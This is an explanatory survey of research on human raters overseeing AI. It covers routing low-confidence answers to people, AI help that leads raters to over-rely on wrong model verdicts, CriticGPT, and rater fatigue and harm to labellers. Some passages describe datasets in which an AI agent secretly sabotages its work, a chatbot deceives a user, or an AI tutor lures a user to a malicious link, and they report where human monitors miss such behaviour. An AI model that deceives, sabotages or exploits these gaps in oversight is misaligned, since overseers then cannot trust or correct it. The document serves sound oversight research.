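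Like active selection, routing misses the AI's confident mistakes. By these figures, the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, which leaves roughly 125 errors that no rater saw. The raters made about 80 errors on their 280 sentences. Without those errors, overall accuracy would still have been only 93.5%.

### The labour saved

In this first wave of the study, raters made an average of 25.2 judgements an hour. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, rating all 1,918 sentences takes

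1,918 × 5.5 / 25.2 = 419 hours

Rating only the 280 low-confidence sentences takes 61 hours, which cuts rating time by 85%. But raters worked more slowly in later waves, and the reduction is smaller if they rate the 280 sentences at that slower pace.

| Source of the rate | Ratings per hour | Hours for 280 sentences | Saving compared with 419 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 25.2 | 61 | 85% |
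| Follow-up with evidence | 14.8 | 104 | 75% |
| Second wave | 14.2 | 108 | 74% |
| Third wave | 13.0 | 118 | 72% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable. In the first wave, people worked without AI help on every sentence, including the easy ones. In the second wave and the follow-up, they saw only sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or less, and most people had AI material to read. The third wave covered all 1,918 sentences again, but three of its four groups had AI help. At the third wave's rate, having people rate every sentence would take 811 hours instead of 419, and routing would again save 85%.

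The first-wave rate may also be too high for this purpose. It counts every rating, but the analysis used only each person's first 28, and fast raters presumably produced many of the discarded ratings.

At $15 an hour, the wage used in the costing at the start, the full job costs about $6,280, and checking just the 280 sentences costs between $920 and $1,780. But the AI has to check every sentence 50 times, which makes 95,900 runs. Routing therefore saves money only if each run, including its web searches, costs less than about five cents. Jain and colleagues don't report what the runs cost.

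A developer who already trusts the AI would instead compare routing with using the AI alone. Routing adds at least 61 hours of work and produces about 30 more correct verdicts, or about two hours for each extra correct verdict. That might be reasonable for medical claims but wasteful for film trivia.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Routing has worked less well on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried it on 1,586 questions from eight datasets covering expert knowledge, factual questions, long texts and deception detection. They set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, which the study was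 far too small to distinguish from zero.

Sending questions to people could improve accuracy less than the difference between people and AI might suggest, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Xu and colleagues had already left out a ninth dataset, of short factual questions, because the AI was right on 98.3% of them.

The AI's confidence also did little to identify the questions where people could help, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception tasks, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that routing added little on average across eight sets of safety judgements.

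A developer needs to test routing on each new task, with reference labels for both confident and unconfident answers. The labels cost money, but without them the developer can't tell whether the questions sent to people are the ones people are good at answering.

### Ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 low-confidence sentences. Its verdicts on these were less accurate than the raters', but its searches might still have found something useful.

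The second wave had ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and the quotes the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence. The last group saw a "debate" of two full fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone who had AI help also saw warnings that it could be misleading.

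Only the search results with evidence significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% for single raters (p = 0.023). Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right helps explain why.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
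| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but they over-relied on it when it was wrong and did much worse than people without help. Also showing them the AI's confidence didn't prevent this. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning over-relied on the AI too. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, but not significantly.

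Raters who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that a search can find good information even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Routing makes over-reliance more harmful because it sends people the sentences on which the AI is least accurate. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the net gain was less than three points. If it had been right on 90% and raters had responded the same way, the gain would have been nearly 12 points. Assistance that works well across a whole dataset can therefore be a bad choice for the sentences routed to people.

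Neither search results alone nor the debate made a significant difference in either case. Raters may have ignored them. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, and Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate in general.

The benefit of evidence isn't firmly established either. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still have a p-value of 0.023 or lower about 19% of the time.

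### Time, bonuses and a second look at evidence

All nine kinds of help made raters slower. Raters took longest when they saw only search results, perhaps because they had nothing else to rely on and read the results carefully. Showing evidence also added a lot of time. Jain and colleagues asked raters how helpful the AI was but did not measure the raters' cognitive load.

They also tried paying for accuracy. Raters who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay, which doubled what they were paid. Without AI help, raters' accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which was not significant. Their accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%, so the bonus may have encouraged them to work harder on difficult cases. But it didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

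The second wave produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran a follow-up in which 264 people rated sentences with the help of search results and evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone.

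People and AI together were more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity. At the follow-up's rate of 14.8 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences would take 104 hours and yield about 69 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or one for every hour and a half of work. That is less than the two hours per additional correct verdict without evidence, even though people rated more slowly with evidence.

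But the follow-up had no unaided group working at the same time, and it was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

### Practised raters

A third wave used the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this task and with similar ones from other teams. Without help, single raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they scored 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the second wave.

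The majority's improvement is less clear. It was right on 85.8% of all sentences in the third wave, but the study gives its first-wave accuracy as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, so the gain was either about five points or about one.

Routing still worked with the practised raters, but AI help no longer added anything significant.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy with routing |
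|---|---|
| No AI help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The fullest help lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Jain and colleagues also tried matching the kind of help to the AI's confidence. They gave raters evidence for the sentences the AI was least certain about and fuller help for those in the middle. This did no better than using one kind of help throughout.

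These results make it less certain how much of the earlier rise to 91.3% came from the evidence. On the 280 sentences used in the follow-up, single raters had earlier scored 75.1% with evidence, and practised raters scored almost as high without it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. The third wave shows that routing can succeed with a fresh set of human ratings, but it reused the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it didn't test how well the threshold would work on new material.

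A developer may gain more from keeping experienced raters than from building them an assistant. Practice improved raters' accuracy on both easy and hard sentences, while evidence takes time to read and seems to help mainly people who are new to the task. An assistant that helped in a pilot study may need to be tested again a few months later, because the same raters may have become better at the task than the assistant.

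### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI tried a more direct kind of help with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that points out possible mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It was meant to help the raters who judge ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. Some of the mistakes were security flaws, but most of the material was ordinary programming.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained its critic largely on code from ChatGPT in which raters had deliberately inserted subtle bugs. The raters described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier than usual because they knew what a good critique should mention. McAleese and colleagues used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

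The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. Each review took them about 50 minutes. On code with naturally occurring bugs, other raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. When a person edited CriticGPT's comments, raters preferred the result to an unaided person's critique 60% of the time.

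People using CriticGPT found more of the serious problems than people working without it, but no more than CriticGPT found alone. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and critiques with more comments were more likely to include both real and invented bugs. People helped by removing some of these false alarms, so the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but still more than critiques written by people alone.

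McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, the researchers asked a second person to recheck the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the critic had already picked out the answers in the first group. Some of the critic's value may therefore come from choosing which answers to recheck.

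Most of these results depend on people's opinions of critiques. In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues measured accuracy directly, using automatic tests to determine which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. An early version of the critic didn't significantly help them.

McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on the assisted labels, the step that matters most here, because of the expense. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better labels and a better model. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the labels, and they don't report that using one saved raters any time.

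OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to build such critics into its rating process. A year and a half later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can search the whole codebase and run code, and it reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's own software. It mainly helps engineers rather than raters, but engineers' attention is scarce too.

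Trębacz and colleagues trained it to make fewer false alarms, even though it then misses some real bugs. They judge a comment by its expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. For a minor fault that would waste only six minutes, the chance has to be above 94%. CriticGPT's trivial complaints could therefore take up more of a reviewer's time than they saved, even when they were correct.

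Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the successor's comments. Trębacz and colleagues still call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team could treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

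## Testing AI help for raters on eight sets of safety judgements

In the fact-checking study, a confidence score identified sentences that people judged better than the AI did. Most safety judgements aren't fact-checks, though. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi and colleagues tried routing and AI help on eight kinds of judgement, including whether a robot should refuse a task and whether an AI system is deceiving someone. (Rishub Jain, a first author of the fact-checking study, led the project. The team is not the one that built DxHF.)

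The researchers recruited 416 human raters through Prolific and paid them $15 each for a session of about an hour. Several of the researchers work at Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind staff. Its launch announcement, *Sampura Research: Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, points out that most research on overseeing AI uses language models in place of human raters, partly because this is cheaper and faster.

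### What the raters judged

| Dataset | What the rater decides | Items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Attune | Which of two chatbot replies a user preferred | 800 |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse | 640 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 464 |
| BBEH-Safety | The answer to a puzzle about logic, sarcasm or humour | 300 |
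| FACTS | The answer to a factual question that usually needs a web search | 300 |
| Diff-Aware | Questions about bias, based on laws and medical sources | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its work | 106 |

Shi and colleagues call all 3,957 items relevant to safety, but only 31% concern dangerous actions or deception. The questions about cultures make up another 31%.

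The researchers also left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. For example, they excluded a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model was right 95.8% of the time. The results therefore apply to tasks that are still hard for models, and people would have less to contribute on an average safety task.

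Each item received nine human judgements, three made without help and three with each of two kinds of AI help, for a total of 35,613. The most common answer in each group of three counts as the human answer.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues use two quantities to measure how much people could add to a model. H is 1 if the human answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and A is defined the same way for the model's answer.

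opportunity = P(H = 1, A = 0)

risk = P(H = 0, A = 1)

The opportunity is the share of items on which a person's answer would correct the model. The risk is the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. Their answers combined like this:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
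|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

A perfect router would always choose a right answer if either source had one:

accuracy with perfect routing = P(A = 1) + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Its gain over the better single source is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points.

No real router can reach 78%, because it would need the correct answers in advance. People and Sonnet disagreed on 28.2% of the items, and Sonnet was right in 55% of those cases. To beat Sonnet alone, a router therefore has to choose the right side in more than 55% of the disagreements. If it chose correctly in 70% of them, overall accuracy would be 69.5%.

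The opportunity would have been larger, at 21.7%, if people and Sonnet had made their mistakes independently. They often failed on the same items, but two AI models did so even more often. On the items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, perfect routing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have reached 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and people. People and Gemini were about equally accurate on those items, so the difference comes from which items each got wrong. A second model is much cheaper than three raters but less likely to correct the first one's mistakes.

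People corrected Sonnet both when it missed hazards and when it raised false alarms. On the robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. In reports from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet wrongly flagged as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, while people wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet judged correctly.

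### Two kinds of help

Both kinds of help come from Xu and colleagues, who tested them on 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini was uncertain. In one version, raters saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, roughly the model's own level of 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which was not a significant gain, on those it had answered incorrectly. Raters adopted the model's wrong answer on 61% of those occasions. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

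Shi and colleagues therefore had Sonnet write up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument, and showed them in random order. They also hid Sonnet's confidence.

The other kind of help is decomposition. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was low, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The method worked well for questions that required several separate look-ups but got all 17 deception questions wrong, although the majority of unaided raters had got nine of them right. For a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, the model produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

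To prevent this, Shi and colleagues made the model state the overall question first and explain how each subtask relates to it. Gemini then answers each subtask several times. If its answers mostly agree, it fills in that answer, which the rater can change. The rater answers the remaining subtasks, and Gemini either splits the unresolved ones further or drafts a final answer for the rater to review. The change seems to have worked, since people with subtasks were right 71.7% of the time on the SHADE-Arena transcripts, compared with about 61% without help.

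### Fewer corrections where they matter

Overall accuracy hardly moved with either kind of help. Splitting the items by whether the model itself was right gives a very different result.

| Items | No help | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Sonnet right | 76% | 84% | – |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Gemini right | 78% | – | 89% |
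| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

(The whole-number percentages are calculations from the study's other figures.)

With three candidates, people corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. They also gained about 190 right answers on items that Sonnet had already got right, but these don't help a developer who already has Sonnet's answers. The opportunity shrank from 12.7% to 7.1%, so even perfect routing would reach only 72.4%. With subtasks, the ceiling for Gemini and people fell from 76.6% to about 71%.

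When Shi and colleagues weighted all eight datasets equally, individual raters' accuracy on the model's mistakes fell by 12.6 points with candidates and 10.8 with subtasks, so the pattern doesn't depend on the largest datasets.

Accuracy also fell on detailed robot plans that were unsafe. People recognised 89.7% of these as unsafe without help, 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with subtasks. They became more accurate on safe plans, so an average over all plans would hide much of this drop.

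These results compare different groups of people. The researchers collected their judgements in separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people to groups at random. For the robot tasks, only 11 people made all 1,920 unaided judgements, while 21 people worked with candidates and 43 with subtasks. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could account for part of the difference on unsafe plans. The overall drop is harder to explain that way, because it is large, covers many more raters and appears with both kinds of help.

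Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes in their data processing that distorted the comparison until they corrected them. The FACTS data mistakenly included older unaided judgements, which gave the unaided group about seven votes per question instead of three and made its majority vote look more accurate. On CulturalBench, the software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because people typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none of the assisted answers, because the assisted screens controlled the format. The discarded answers accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on this dataset.

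### How the help misled people

Hiding Sonnet's ranking didn't stop raters from following it. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Sonnet probably wrote more persuasive arguments for the candidate it ranked first.

In one Liar's Bench conversation, a chatbot assumed that a user was male and told them they were "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder. The chatbot was then asked about the user's gender and replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's top answer was that the chatbot had been truthful, and two of the three assisted raters agreed, even though another candidate answer mentioned the contradiction.

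The subtasks often left people with nothing to do except check. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of them, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Dividing a question can also make one opinion look like several. On an Attune item, Gemini filled in a series of smaller answers that all favoured the same reply, and all three raters chose that reply. The unaided raters had all chosen the other one, which was also the original user's choice. (Attune is a weak test of accuracy, since raters couldn't see the earlier conversation that the user had in mind.)

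Wrong answers to early subtasks misled raters on FACTS. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the screen showed only its subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

### Did the help save time?

Shi and colleagues recorded the time for each item but published only the percentage change in median time for each dataset and kind of help. They don't give average times in seconds, so readers can't calculate how much the help added to the price of a judgement. They don't claim an overall saving, and they conclude that large increases in completion time did not consistently make people more accurate.

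In the individual cases described, raters with AI help were sometimes slower and sometimes faster than those without it. Raters who saw Gemini's subtasks on the Attune item took between 57 and 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds without help, and all reached the answer that didn't match the user's choice. On the eating-disorder conversation, one assisted rater finished in nine seconds, while the unaided raters took at least 22. A fast judgement saves nothing if the rater just accepted the model's answer, because the developer could have had that answer without paying a rater. The study reports no questionnaire on cognitive load, so it's unclear whether the help made the work feel easier or harder.

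### Little gain from routing

Shi and colleagues also tested whether software could choose between the collected human and AI answers. They measured the model's confidence in four ways, including prompting it to state its confidence and counting how many of five answers agreed. They then tested three routing rules. The first chose whichever source was more confident, and the second sent items to people when the model's confidence was below a threshold. The third used both confidence scores to predict which source was right.

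Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human group, the best routing rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below whichever of people or the model did better alone. Choosing the rule after seeing the test results favours routing, but comparing it with the better source is a demanding test, because a developer may not know in advance which source that will be. On CulturalBench, for example, routing raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.0% to 70.0%, but people alone scored 71.0%.

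Routing items to unaided people improved slightly on Sonnet alone over the whole test set. The rule that used both confidence scores raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, out of a possible 79.1%. But it needs three people to answer every item before it can choose, which comes to more than 300 human judgements for each additional right answer. The threshold rule reached 67.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. It would be far cheaper to use, because it needs only the model's confidence to choose and sent about 10% of the items to people, or roughly 40 judgements per additional right answer.

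Routing worked so poorly mainly because the models were often confidently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people had judged correctly, and the first rule kept Sonnet's answer on all 39. Across the three datasets on dangerous actions and deception, the rule missed about 59% of the available human corrections. A different method that ignored confidence missed the same corrections.

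That method had a language model decide from the question alone who should answer it. Its instructions came from patterns in Xu and colleagues' data. For example, people had noticed an AI tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links. The instructions didn't transfer well. Compared with the AI alone, they improved results by about five points on Liar's Bench, worsened them by about seven points on CulturalBench, and had no significant effect on average. Methods based on the internal workings of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, didn't produce consistent gains either.

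### Why the fact-checking study found a gain

Jain and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.6 points with routing alone and by more when they gave people evidence. Their study differs from the later one in almost every part of the design:

| | Fact-checking | Eight sets of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking one sentence | Many, from puzzles to robot plans |
| AI answers behind each confidence score | About 33 | Five, when counting agreement |
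| Human ratings per item, without help | 5.5 on average | 3 |
| Most successful or only help | Search results and quotes | Candidate answers or subtasks |
| Could the assistant search the web? | Yes | No |
| Choice of routing threshold | On the same items as the result | On separate items |

So much changed at once that no single difference can explain the result. The choice of threshold is probably not the main reason, because a range of thresholds worked in the fact-checking study.

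How much routing helps depends on the task. FACTS is the dataset most like fact-checking, and routing between Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy on it from 81.2% to 86.2%, a larger gain than in the fact-checking study. With Gemini, which was already right on 89.2% of these questions, the best rule added only 0.4 percentage points. In Xu and colleagues' study, routing on a similar set of questions produced three more right answers out of 180. People can look up a fact, which gives them a source of information that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, but they can't look up whether an AI's message is deceptive.

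To be useful for routing, a confidence score has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a calibrated score may not do that. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is no use for routing. Shi and colleagues measured the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, compared with about 0.5 on Xu and colleagues' deception tasks. Jain and colleagues had more runs to count, and people were also about 11 points more accurate than the AI on their low-confidence items. On some of the later tasks, a low score only meant that the question was hard for everyone. For instance, when Sonnet's five answers to a BBEH-Safety puzzle were split, it was still right more often than people were when they disagreed with it.

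AI help had its worst result on FACTS, probably because of a difference in search access. Shi and colleagues let Sonnet search the web when they tested it alone, but not when it wrote candidates for raters. Seeing those candidates lowered people's accuracy on the test questions from 80.4% to 53.3%, presumably because many accepted a plausible name instead of looking it up. The same routing rule reached 86.2% accuracy with unaided people and 77.1% with these raters.

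The kind of help may matter even when the assistant can search. In the fact-checking study, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts caused over-reliance similar to that in the later study, while showing evidence alone did not. Shi and colleagues did not test evidence alone, but they recommend it as a starting point. They also suggest asking raters for their own answer before showing them any advice, which would preserve an independent judgement but might take longer. They want researchers to test both ideas on cases where the model is confident but wrong.

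## Fatigue and exposure to harmful material

The raters in Shi and colleagues' study worked for about an hour, but professional labelers work full shifts. Some who label safety data spend those shifts reading about abuse and violence. This work can harm them, and tired or distressed people may also judge less carefully.

### Full shifts of abusive text

In late 2021, OpenAI was building a detector for violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, to filter such content out of ChatGPT's answers and its training data. It sent tens of thousands of passages to be labelled by Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation of the project, draws on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50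 an hour, which Sama says also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every 2.2 to 3.6 minutes. Sama put the number at 70, or nearly eight minutes each. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed. Unless most passages were short, workers could only have met the higher quota by skimming. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally.

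Raters of ordinary chatbot answers also work under time pressure. Those who checked answers from Google's Bard chatbot in 2023 sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Google warned in its instructions that the answers might misrepresent their sources, so a careful rater had to read the sources too. In 2025, GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Google's AI, dismissed more than 200 of them after they had asked for better pay and conditions and tried to unionise, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays reporting by WIRED.

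The Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed American data workers. More than half of those who receive an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Disputes in Kenya continued in 2026. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes an association of data labellers that is campaigning against low pay in AI training and moderation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that moderators in Nairobi were pressing Meta in November over damage to their mental health. Those moderators review social media posts rather than AI output. Most research on exposure to harmful material also concerns moderators. It is relevant to raters because both groups look at disturbing items and decide whether they break a rule, but moderators see many more images and videos, while people who rate chatbots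 mostly read.

### Agreement over seven batches

Developers often report raters' agreement as a single figure for a whole dataset, which can hide a decline over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the exact time of every label. Three students sorted 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The task had no safety element. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets each.

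Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The study used a version of kappa that assumes every label is equally likely by chance. With five labels, these values mean that two students agreed on about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is "excellent" by a common convention.

As the work went on, two of the three students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. Runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch, when agreement fell most steeply. This suggests that they had stopped judging each tweet separately.

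A developer who looked only for hasty raters would have missed the problem. The students' average time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. They also spent as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disputed.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. Another possibility is that the students were in the same room and discussed the tweets, although the software hid their labels from one another.

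The average time between the students' labels for the same tweet also grew, from less than a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, and the work ran into the end of the semester. So the study can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of coursework or of gradually forgetting the guidelines. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all raters label a batch within the same short period and watching for long runs of the same label. Both cost almost nothing. Watching for runs seems more useful for safety work, because raters who label at the same time may also make the same mistakes.

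Quality can fall much sooner than this, as free rewriting did within half an hour in Shahriari and colleagues' experiment.

### Teaching raters a harder way to judge

Training labelers is a common remedy for poor labels, but it adds to their work. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to compare two short paths in a delivery game in a way that matched the assumptions built into the learning software. A vehicle in the game loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

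Most software assumes that people prefer the path that earned more points. Another approach assumes that they prefer the path with less "regret", which is the number of points lost compared with the best possible play. Suppose the destination is five moves away and each path lasts three moves. Path A goes away from the destination and collects two coins, scoring −1 point. Path B goes straight towards it and collects none, scoring −3. A has earned more so far, but B has less regret because it can still finish with 45 points, while A can finish with at most 41. To see this, a rater has to work out the best way to finish from the end of each path.

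Ten people learned the points rule, ten learned the regret rule and ten learned neither. Each then judged 50 pairs of paths. Both lessons brought people's choices significantly closer to the rule they had learned. Only the regret lesson improved what the software learned from those choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but after the lesson people had to learn a new game, with a spaceship and different scoring, and judge paths from that. The points rule carried over to the new game, but the regret lesson, which was the more useful of the two, no longer had a significant effect.

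In one experiment, people who learned a demanding rule based on regret and then moved to a new game reported significantly more trouble focusing and following the rule. The researchers suspect fatigue, but the participants may also have understood the rule less well, and it is hard to tell confusion from tiredness in self-reports. The groups were small, and the task had nothing to do with safety. Still, raters of harmful content often have to learn long guidelines first, so developers might do well to schedule the lesson and the labelling on different days. Changing only the wording of the question, which requires no lesson, also shifted people's choices in some versions of the experiment.

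### Greyscale and blur

Another way to protect people is to make each item less upsetting. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tried this with Google's reviewers during their normal work. The reviewers saw ordinary images for two weeks, then either greyscale or blurred images for another two, with the option to view the originals.

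In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) found that showing images in greyscale improved reviewers' positive mood, and reviewers still flagged the most violent images effectively. Blurring the images lowered their positive mood and frustrated them. Neither method changed their negative mood, but Lewitzka and Takarangi note that the groups, with 76 people for greyscale and 37 for blur, were probably too small to detect a modest effect. The trial compared reviewers' results with their own from two weeks earlier, so other changes at work could have affected the findings.

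In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested whether blur works better when people can adjust it. They recruited about 100 crowd workers for each of six designs. Each worker sorted nine images: three sexual, three violent and three safe. In three designs, the images started strongly blurred, but the worker could reduce the blur with a slider, clear small areas permanently by clicking, or clear them temporarily by pointing the mouse.

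| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur |
|---|---|
| Medium blur that stays | −11.5 points |
| Strong blur that stays | −26.9 points |
| Strong blur with a slider | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| Strong blur, click to clear | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Strong blur, point to clear | +0.4 points (not significant) |

Completion time and effort did not differ significantly between designs, except for the one that required clicking. Das and colleagues conclude that adjustable blur reduces the emotional impact. According to Lewitzka and Takarangi, workers with the slider reported a significantly more positive mood than those who saw unblurred images, while permanent blur made no such difference. Being able to adjust the blur may therefore matter more than seeing less of the image. But nine images are very few compared with the 700 to 2,000 difficult items that moderators assess each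 day, according to an estimate Lewitzka and Takarangi cite.

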